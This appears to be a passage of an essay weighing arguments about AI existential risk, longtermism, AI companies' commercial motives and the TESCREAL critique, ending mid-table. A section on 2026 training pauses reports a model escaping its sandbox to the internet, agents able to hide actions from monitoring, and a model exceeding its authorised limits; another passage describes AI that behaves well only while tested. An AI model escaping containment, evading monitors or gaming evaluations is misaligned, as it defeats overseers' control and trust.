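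Whether this reply works depends on how we combine the theories. Suppose that someone gives a 1 per cent chance to total utilitarianism, with its 10¹⁶ future lives, and a 99 per cent chance to a theory that counts only the 8.3 billion people alive now. If they multiply each theory's stakes by its probability, total utilitarianism comes to 10¹⁴ lives and the other theory to about 8 billion, so the theory they consider very unlikely outweighs the other by a factor of about 12,000. Cremer and Kemp mention this problem. Bostrom and Ord have suggested treating the theories like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to their probability. A party with one seat in a hundred can bargain for some spending on the far future, but it cannot dictate everything.

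Another reply relies on side constraints, rules that limit what a person may do even to get a better result. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill apply their claim about what we ought to do only to choices that break no serious side constraint. Choosing which charity to support meets that condition, but defrauding customers does not. The reply is weaker if the constraints can give way when enough is at stake. Many people think it would be right to break a promise to save a million lives, and someone who believes that 10³⁸ lives depend on a lie may feel that the stakes are high enough to override any constraint.

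Utilitarians have their own reason for following rules. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people are good at persuading themselves that what benefits them also benefits the world. If 95 of every 100 people who sincerely conclude that a fraud would do good are mistaken, all 100 would do better to follow the rule against fraud. Brennan applies the same reasoning to genocide in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, arguing that anyone who calculates that it is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake.

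The remaining reply is to reject arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. Philosophers call the problem with such arguments "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the prize is so large that its expected value still exceeds that of the wallet. Bostrom presented his well-known version of the story as a puzzle, and most longtermists think something has gone wrong if Pascal hands over the money.

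Nobody has found a fully satisfactory explanation of what has gone wrong. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, but the threshold has to apply to the total risk, or the result will depend on how we divide up the dangers. If a disaster could happen in 100,000 separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, a threshold of 1 in a million would rule out all of them, although together they amount to a risk of about 1 per cent.

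Most risk advocates don't need to solve the puzzle, because they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least several per cent, which is reason enough to act for the sake of people alive now. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion, and still wanted society to reorganise around it, could appeal only to the vast future.

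## Does talk of utopia and extinction serve AI companies?

A person who cares nothing for the far future may still have a reason to talk about it, because such talk can attract money. Critics who accuse AI companies of this often merge three claims:

- Companies profit when people believe that AI will soon transform the world or end it.
- Risk advocates spread that belief because of the profit.
- Talk about superintelligence draws attention away from the harm that AI does now.

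Any of these claims can be true without the others. A company can profit from a professor's warning even if the professor gains nothing, and a warning that makes no one any money could still draw public attention away from other problems.

### The company as guardian

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, University College Cork lecturer O'Sullivan points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings make executives look like humanity's reluctant guardians, the only people who can handle such a dangerous technology, and so let them ask for huge amounts of capital, light regulation and control over the decisions.

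He thinks the warnings also persuade investors. Profits seem unimportant if a company is about to make humanity's last invention, and he believes this explains why Microsoft invested so heavily in OpenAI. Each company can also justify its speed by naming a rival that would be less careful.

O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was only ever about profit. The episode does suggest that financial interests could override the board. But two of the directors who voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism, so some people worried about AI risk acted against the company's commercial interest.

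O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence to Good and to Yudkowsky's circle, who wrote about it decades before anyone earned money from chatbots. Profit cannot explain Good's 1965 paper, though it may explain why executives now repeat the argument. O'Sullivan grants that the early theorists clarified some questions about control, and says problems arise when business and politics distort their ideas.

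People with very different interests have also signed the same warning. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). Altman was raising billions for his company at the time, while Hinton, another signatory, had just left Google.

### The letter that asked for a pause

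In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Three days later Gebru and her co-authors on a 2021 paper about the harms of language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", replied in a statement on the website of her research institute, DAIR (2023).

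They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter ignored three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine instead of its makers. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

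The statement attributes the race to build larger systems to the profit motive, but the letter to longtermism. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, came closer to alleging self-interest. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include Musk's foundation.

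*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* describes how a pause might have benefited some of the signatories. Only OpenAI was thought to have a system as good as GPT-4, so a pause would have given its competitors, where some signatories worked, time to catch up. Musk founded his own AI company that year. This could explain some signatures, but it hardly applies to the professors who signed. The letter also seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising, since it asked everyone to stop making the product.

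### Baptists and bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen also accuses the cautious of serving AI companies, but he expects the companies to gain from more regulation, while O'Sullivan expects them to gain from less. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen borrows an idea that economists took from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the ban because it removed their legal competitors.

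Andreessen's "Baptists" of AI are people who sincerely believe it could kill everyone. His "bootleggers" are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government licensed a few firms and kept out start-ups and free, open models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted a law to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Andreessen says those banks shaped the law and are now much larger.

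He had some reason to be suspicious. Altman said he opposed rules written to suit rich companies, but recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of ability (Fortune, 2023).

Such a rule could protect a large firm. For example, a law might require every AI developer to pay for a safety audit that costs 20 million dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue was 41 million dollars in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so the audit would have taken about half of it. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 16.29 billion dollars, and the audit would have taken about a tenth of one per cent. A company could therefore support a rule now even if the same rule would have crippled it three years earlier.

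Legislators can prevent this by exempting small developers. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024 and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Whether such rules would help OpenAI against smaller rivals depends on which developers would have to comply and what compliance would cost them.

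O'Sullivan and Andreessen could both be right if a company wants strict rules in one area and none in another. But critics who would see self-interest whether a company asks for regulation or resists it have not tested their theory. To test it, they need to say in advance which laws the company would support if it were trying to protect its profits.

The accusation also applies to Andreessen. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, says his optimism pushes up the value of AI companies, and he invests in technology for a living. But AI companies do not all see an advantage in predicting extinction, and some executives have attacked such talk. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public affairs, warned that speculation about the future might crowd out nearer problems.

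Andreessen admits that we should judge people's arguments on the merits and not just attack their motives. He then suggests that some scientists confess guilt to make their work look important, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a Californian cult. His argument on the merits is that AI is code, which is not alive and so cannot have goals or want to kill anyone. Readers can assess this argument without considering his investments. It is not very convincing, because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 without being alive.

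### How much to discount a warning

If warnings about AI are so good for business that a company is equally likely to give one whether or not the danger is real, its warning should not change our estimate of the danger. Suppose the chance of a warning is 90 per cent in both cases (an invented figure). By Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds of danger by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay the same.

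A company's warning should not make a listener less worried unless there is reason to think the company would be more likely to warn about a false danger than a real one. The company's interest in making the claim explains why we hear it so often and so loudly, but we need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

A warning is better evidence of sincere belief when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Suppose an employee would lose money by speaking out, and would have a 20 per cent chance of doing so if convinced of the danger but only a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Hearing the employee speak out quadruples the odds that the employee sincerely believes in the danger, though the employee may still be mistaken.

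### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote it for potential investors, so it is a good place to check which grand claims help to raise money.

Hopeful claims clearly help AI companies. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect put its opportunity at $40 trillion, an estimate of the value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. The company also wrote that AI could help cure major diseases such as cancer. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and hoped to sell about $100 billion in shares.

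The prospectus also contains alarming claims. Anthropic wrote that AI could lead to new biological weapons and develop beyond people's ability to understand and control it. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue companies that don't, so these passages would probably be there even if they put buyers off.

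Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk in the filing, and thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a great mission. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he may notice such omissions more than other readers. If he is right, though, Anthropic did not expect fear of extinction to sell shares.

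Investors also paid attention to ordinary business measures, contrary to what O'Sullivan's account would suggest. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances.

Record revenues are weaker evidence for the critics than they look. Anthropic's revenue rose from 386 million dollars in 2024 to 4.59 billion in 2025, and then to 16.29 billion in six months. According to Financial Express, customers pay by how much they use the company's models, for work such as coding and analysis. They are unlikely to pay more because a model might one day cause human extinction. Most of the 80.7 billion dollar loss in the headline of Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* came from accounting rules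 for bonds that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss was 693 million dollars.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, and Bloomberg reported that it was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising that much money depends on expectations about the future, so grand hopes matter more for fundraising than for sales.

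Talk of existential risk may have grown as a result of investment in AI instead of attracting it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and that the rush of development then made more people worry about catastrophe. The dates fit this explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter that asked for a pause. But OpenAI had been promising investors and recruits AGI for years by then, and that promise may well have helped attract investment.

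### The pauses of 2026

AI companies sometimes paused training in 2026, which they would not have done if their warnings about danger were only advertising. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

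Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trains and tests such models in offline environments.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds a reason for caution about these assurances. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

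OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters reported in September.

These decisions suggest that the companies' concern is more than talk, since a delay can put a company behind its competitors. O'Sullivan wrote that the logic of the race rules out any genuine pause, which now looks too strong. But the pauses were short (eleven days is 3 per cent of a year), and the companies chose when to start and end them. An agent that ignores its limits is also a defective product that could get its maker sued, so a company that had never thought about extinction might have shelved it too.

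Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. This fits O'Sullivan's description of the race quite well. It also suggests a selfish reading of Amodei's call for a general slowdown, because a leading company might keep its lead if everyone slowed down together. In 2023, though, critics suspected that calls for a pause were meant to help companies that were behind. People can find a commercial motive whether the company asking for a pause is ahead or behind, so finding one is weak evidence that the company is acting selfishly.

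Profit is a poorer explanation for why Anthropic employees spoke out about the danger in September 2026, weeks before the company tried to sell shares, or why one of them resigned. Anyone who wanted only to get rich would have found it easier to keep quiet until after the sale, though some of the employees may enjoy the attention or think their warnings will make the company look responsible.

### Do warnings of extinction make people forget present harms?

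Even an honest warning about future AI can distract people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line. Political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested whether talk of an AI doomsday makes people care less about present harms.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

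Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

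Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
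| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
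| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At that threshold, about three would seem confirmed by luck alone, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values to allow for this.

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The other, in Study 2, fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 did not find this fall again.

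In Study 3, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This included the participants who had just read about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present problems.

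Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured opinions right after people had read five headlines, and years of alarming news might have a different effect. Rating scales also let people rate every problem highly, while a legislature has limited time and must choose among them. Some participants also ranked the risks, but the main article reports effects only for the ratings.

### Legislators, funders and researchers

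The study leaves out the people whose attention matters most to the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same point. It counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against the claim that individuals are simply distracted, and lists funding, expertise, regulatory attention and how institutions set their agendas as open questions.

O'Sullivan gives three examples from governments. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest future systems, Britain set up a task force on extreme risks, and the European Union wrote rules for such risks into its AI Act. He acknowledges that the executive order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the AI Act regulates present harms. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

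The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that national governments and existing international bodies were already dealing with the other harms.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of AI catastrophe already shape policy. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement on extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Bengio became chair of a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement, helped draft SB 1047.

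These examples show that risk advocates gained access to politicians, but not that anyone working on present harms lost it. SB 1047 also never became law. Bareis and colleagues assume such a loss when they write that resources spent on one possible future must come from another problem. That is true of a fixed budget, but governments and foundations have greatly increased their total spending on AI.

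They also credit Andreessen, among others, with helping to make existential risk central to American policymaking. Including him is strange, because his 2023 essay calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

Bareis and colleagues have better evidence about academic papers, the main subject of their research. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, and read the 81 that met their criteria. Hardly any discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that a dangerous AI would depend on. Many instead calculated probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look more precise than they are. This is a fair criticism of the papers, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote them would otherwise have studied bias or working conditions. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that critical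 scholars seem to publish elsewhere.

The little evidence about funding weighs against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute 1 million dollars for three years in 2021, and 1.1 million for two years in August 2023, after the wave of publicity about extinction. This raised its annual support from about 330,000 to 550,000 dollars. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than 200 million dollars for work that mostly concerned present harms. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly, and groups working on present harms might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

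Researchers could test this by counting parliamentary hearings, grants or news stories on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, has already sorted them by whether they deal with short-term problems, long-term ones or both. Repeating the review every few years would show whether the share devoted to present harms was shrinking. To tell whether extinction warnings caused any decline, researchers would also need to compare countries where the warnings got a lot of coverage with countries where they got little.

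## When does the label replace an argument?

Researchers can count hearings and grants to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but they cannot test a one-word accusation until somebody spells out its claims. The best-known example is TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven ideologies.

### Seven ideologies in one acronym

In a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explained the acronym as a way to avoid repeating a string of long words. Gebru and Torres published their full case in the journal *First Monday* the next year. They ask why companies treat AGI as the obvious goal of AI research and answer that the goal comes from a family of movements that share ideas, members and money. The table follows the educational group Globaia's digest of the paper.

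| Ideology | Central belief | Some people linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Max More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, and in the 1990s Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | A Singularity is coming and will transform humanity | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
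| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | MacAskill, Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Greaves |

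The paper's subtitle links these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its eugenicists encouraged some people to have children and prevented others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, with the prospect of using genetic engineering to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the seven ideologies in this second wave. Their main link is Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also point to messages on the Extropian mailing list that ranked races by intelligence, and to a continuing fascination with IQ.

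Gebru and Torres's evidence about people and money is stronger. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in several of the movements. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Gebru and Torres also name Musk, Peter Thiel and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the billionaires who have funded these movements or share their vision.

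Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. Their thesis is about what started the AGI race and who funds it, so we cannot infer from it what a particular engineer believes.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres also argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups as a result. One of Gebru's own studies makes this causal claim harder to accept. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misjudged at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misjudged 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Each program did one narrow job and had nothing to do with AGI. A company can evidently build a discriminatory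 system without any transhumanist influence, so Gebru and Torres would need to show that AGI projects harm marginalised groups more than other projects do.

### An argument that needs no acronym

The 2018 study gives better support to another argument in their paper, which is about engineering. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the bias because the programs had a defined task. They collected photographs, recorded the right answers and counted the mistakes. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres write that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The argument goes roughly like this:

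1. To test whether a product is safe, engineers have to know what people will use it for and under what conditions.
2. Companies want AGI to do almost any task.
3. Nobody can list all the uses and conditions of such a system.
4. So nobody can show that it is safe before people start using it.

None of these steps involves Huxley, IQ or billionaires. The reasoning would be just as strong if nobody building AGI were interested in longevity drugs, and a reader who finds the history of eugenics unconvincing still has to answer the argument.

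Some risk advocates have a similar worry. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that plan far ahead and that nobody can test safely. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might itself be dangerous.

There are some answers to the engineering argument. People buy general-purpose computers although nobody has listed every use of them, and employers hire staff without testing them on every task. A hospital can also try out a general AI model on its own records and approve it only for writing summaries. But such a trial only helps a buyer who chooses one use and checks it, not a company that offers the same system to everybody, since people will find uses the company never thought of. The argument therefore gives clearer support to limits on the uses for which companies may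 sell a system than to a ban on building one.

### Is it a conspiracy theory?

In a 2023 essay, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh accused the critics of thinking like conspiracy theorists. Hughes is the sociologist who had warned fellow transhumanists about millennial thinking, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They shared some of the objections to these ideologies and to the rich men who promote them, but they thought Gebru and Torres had grouped very different people together and left out the progressive wing of each movement. They were still making this case in July 2025, on *Are we living in fast times*, an episode of the podcast Bungacast.

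Hughes and Sennesh have a point that such ideas also have a history on the left. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the communist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people with mechanical bodies living in space, long before any technology billionaire took an interest. Hughes and Sennesh also fear that condemning all such ideas will discourage people on the left from thinking about new technologies at all.

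"Conspiracy theory" is also a label, and it fits badly here. A conspiracy theorist claims that people are coordinating in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres cite public mailing lists, books and donations. The overlaps are real. Apart from cosmism, most of the seven labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Many people in these circles also think parents should be free to choose their children's genes, which some philosophers call "liberal eugenics". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers embryo selection as one way to raise human intelligence, although he gives selective breeding a single paragraph and sets it aside as slow and politically and morally difficult. Critics can describe a group that exists even if their grouping is unflattering and they exaggerate the harm its members do.

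Brennan agrees that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who hardly think about their shared belief in elections and free speech, though a medieval peasant would notice it.

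Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a single creed. Effective altruists, Brennan writes, quite commonly worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. The real disagreement is often about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which would give a longtermist reason to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists campaign about AI instead because they think it is more dangerous. Someone who shared their whole moral philosophy but disagreed about that could put the climate first.

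The end of Brennan's essay is weaker. Torres has called for slowing or stopping technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That is a good question about Torres's proposals, but it has no bearing on whether the seven movements form a bundle.

### Four substitutions

The acronym makes it easy to offer evidence for one claim and conclude another. Torres's article clearly moves from one member to the whole group, starting with its definition of a "TESCREAList". Early in the article, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it means "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". There are 128 possible combinations of accepting or rejecting each of the seven ideologies. The first definition covers the 64 combinations with at least four acceptances, and the second covers 120, even if being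 "linked" to an ideology means accepting it. If it means less than that, a person could qualify without believing any of them.

One member's behaviour is weak evidence about a group this large. After people discovered a racist email he had sent in the 1990s, Bostrom complained that "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" was distracting him from important matters. Truthdig presents this as an attitude that many in the community share, and Torres concludes, "When one believes they are literally saving the world, everything else looks trivial". But the movement's largest donor was also giving heavily to the fight against malaria, which it evidently didn't find trivial. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* likewise objects that critics use the label to attribute the worst qualities of any believer to all the others.

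Other writers conclude that a belief is false because of its origin. The blog post *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* notes that prominent people are voicing concerns about superintelligent AI, but objects that "these ideologies have deeply racist foundations". Even if that is entirely true, whether superintelligence is dangerous depends on facts about machines. The eugenicist Francis Galton introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, another committed eugenicist, worked out much of the mathematics that medical researchers use. A trial that relies on Fisher's methods can still show that a drug works.

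A third kind of argument is guilt by association. Torres writes that "the stench of eugenics is all over the TESCREAL community", and as evidence quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 essay about the possibility that intellectually talented people have fewer children and that humanity will slowly evolve into a less brainy species. The quotation omits the rest of the passage, where Bostrom says that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century and that human evolution is much too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it. He also expects that parents will soon be able to choose genes for intelligence, which does support Torres's view that he is sympathetic to liberal eugenics.

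All of this concerns Bostrom's opinions about genetics, and none of it is evidence about a programmer who took a job at an institute he once advised. If association were enough to condemn someone, it would condemn the critics too. Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, and Torres writes of having taken part in the TESCREAL movement for a decade.

Finally, some critics treat the motive for a belief as evidence that the belief is false. Grba describes the ideas of AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity as "devices for entertaining infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". Some believers may well have such fantasies, but that wouldn't show that the ideas are wrong. Robert Goddard traced his career to an afternoon in 1899 when, at seventeen, he climbed a cherry tree and daydreamed about a machine that could fly to Mars. In 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled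 rocket. Anyone who wanted to know beforehand whether it would fly had to examine its fuel and engine rather than Goddard's motives.

### When the source of a belief matters

A speaker's history and interests are relevant when we have only their word to go on, such as when a company describes a safety test without publishing the results.

The origin of a belief also matters if the person would have held it whatever the evidence. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock has no good reason to believe it, even if the clock happens to be right. Similarly, if a man has expected AI to save him since he was fifteen, and no failed prediction has ever changed his mind, his confidence is not evidence that he is right or that he is wrong.

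By this standard, the history of eugenics would matter if today's arguments still relied on a eugenicist's mistake. One possible example is the idea that intelligence is a single inherited quantity on which everyone can be ranked. Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only machines that keep getting better at tasks such as programming, though Good's may seem to require something like this idea. The racism of some people in these movements is relevant to a different question, who should advise governments or run powerful companies, and would be even if their forecasts were perfect.

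The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks we should sometimes judge an idea by its outward signs. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb, he asked his audience to imagine people in robes who live in a remote compound and have an apparently irrefutable argument that aliens will soon land. A listener can examine the argument (the "inside view") or notice the robes and leave (the "outside view"). Cegłowski thought people who are clever enough can argue themselves into almost anything, so a listener who can't find the mistake may still be right to leave.

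He saw several warning signs in the belief in superintelligence, including its grandiosity, its promise of eternal life, and the way it crowds out everything else. In a passage that Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016) reprinted, he said that once trillions of future beings are at stake, "it's not rational to work on any other problem". He also said that his own rich industry was doing nothing for the poor of California.

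Cegłowski also argued about the substance. One of his objections is that intelligence doesn't always bring power. Stephen Hawking was brilliant, but he could not have used his intelligence to make an unwilling cat get into its carrier. The obvious reply is that Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and an AI with money could hire people too.

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in 2017. It agreed that an idea is less credible when its advocates look like cranks, but said that a good argument "screens off" this evidence, so once we have heard the argument, the advocates' appearance should hardly matter.

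A calculation shows when that is true. Suppose that odd-looking groups put forward 1,000 ideas and respectable people another 1,000. Good arguments support 50 of the odd groups' ideas and 500 of the respectable ones. An idea with a good argument has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and any other idea has a 1 per cent chance. (All these figures are invented.)

| What the reader knows | Chance that an odd group's idea is true | Chance that a respectable idea is true |
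|---|---|---|
| Only who proposed it | 4% | 31% |
| The argument is good, and the reader is never fooled | 60% | 60% |
| The argument seems good, but the reader falls for one bad argument in ten | 21% | 55% |

Readers who sometimes fall for bad arguments should consider how odd a group seems, because odd groups make so many bad arguments. The less able a reader is to judge the argument itself, the more weight these outward signs deserve, and someone who knows little about computers may reasonably give them a lot. But that person should conclude "I can't judge this argument, and I don't trust the people who make it" rather than "The argument is wrong."

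Cegłowski opened his talk with an example that also shows the limits of the outside view. Before the first test of the atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski called this a legitimate concern, since nitrogen atoms can fuse and release energy. The physicists had to work out whether the reaction would keep itself going, and their calculations showed that it would die out. A sensible person might have laughed at the fear without doing the calculations, but would have been right only by luck.

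### Two statements checked against the originals

Labels also make it easy to misreport people, because a writer who has a general idea of what techno-utopians believe may not look up what a particular one wrote. Grba makes two claims about Bostrom that readers can check. In the first, he restates Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and lost potential, and adds technological maturity and settlement beyond Earth.

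Grba seems to have read later ideas back into the first paper. "Technological maturity" belongs to Bostrom's classification of 2013, and "long-term potential", another phrase that Grba quotes, is how Ord puts it. Two other writers on opposite sides also change the definition:

| Writer | Existential risk means | Difference from Bostrom's 2002 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Grba | A failure to reach technological maturity or leave Earth | Adds two goals |
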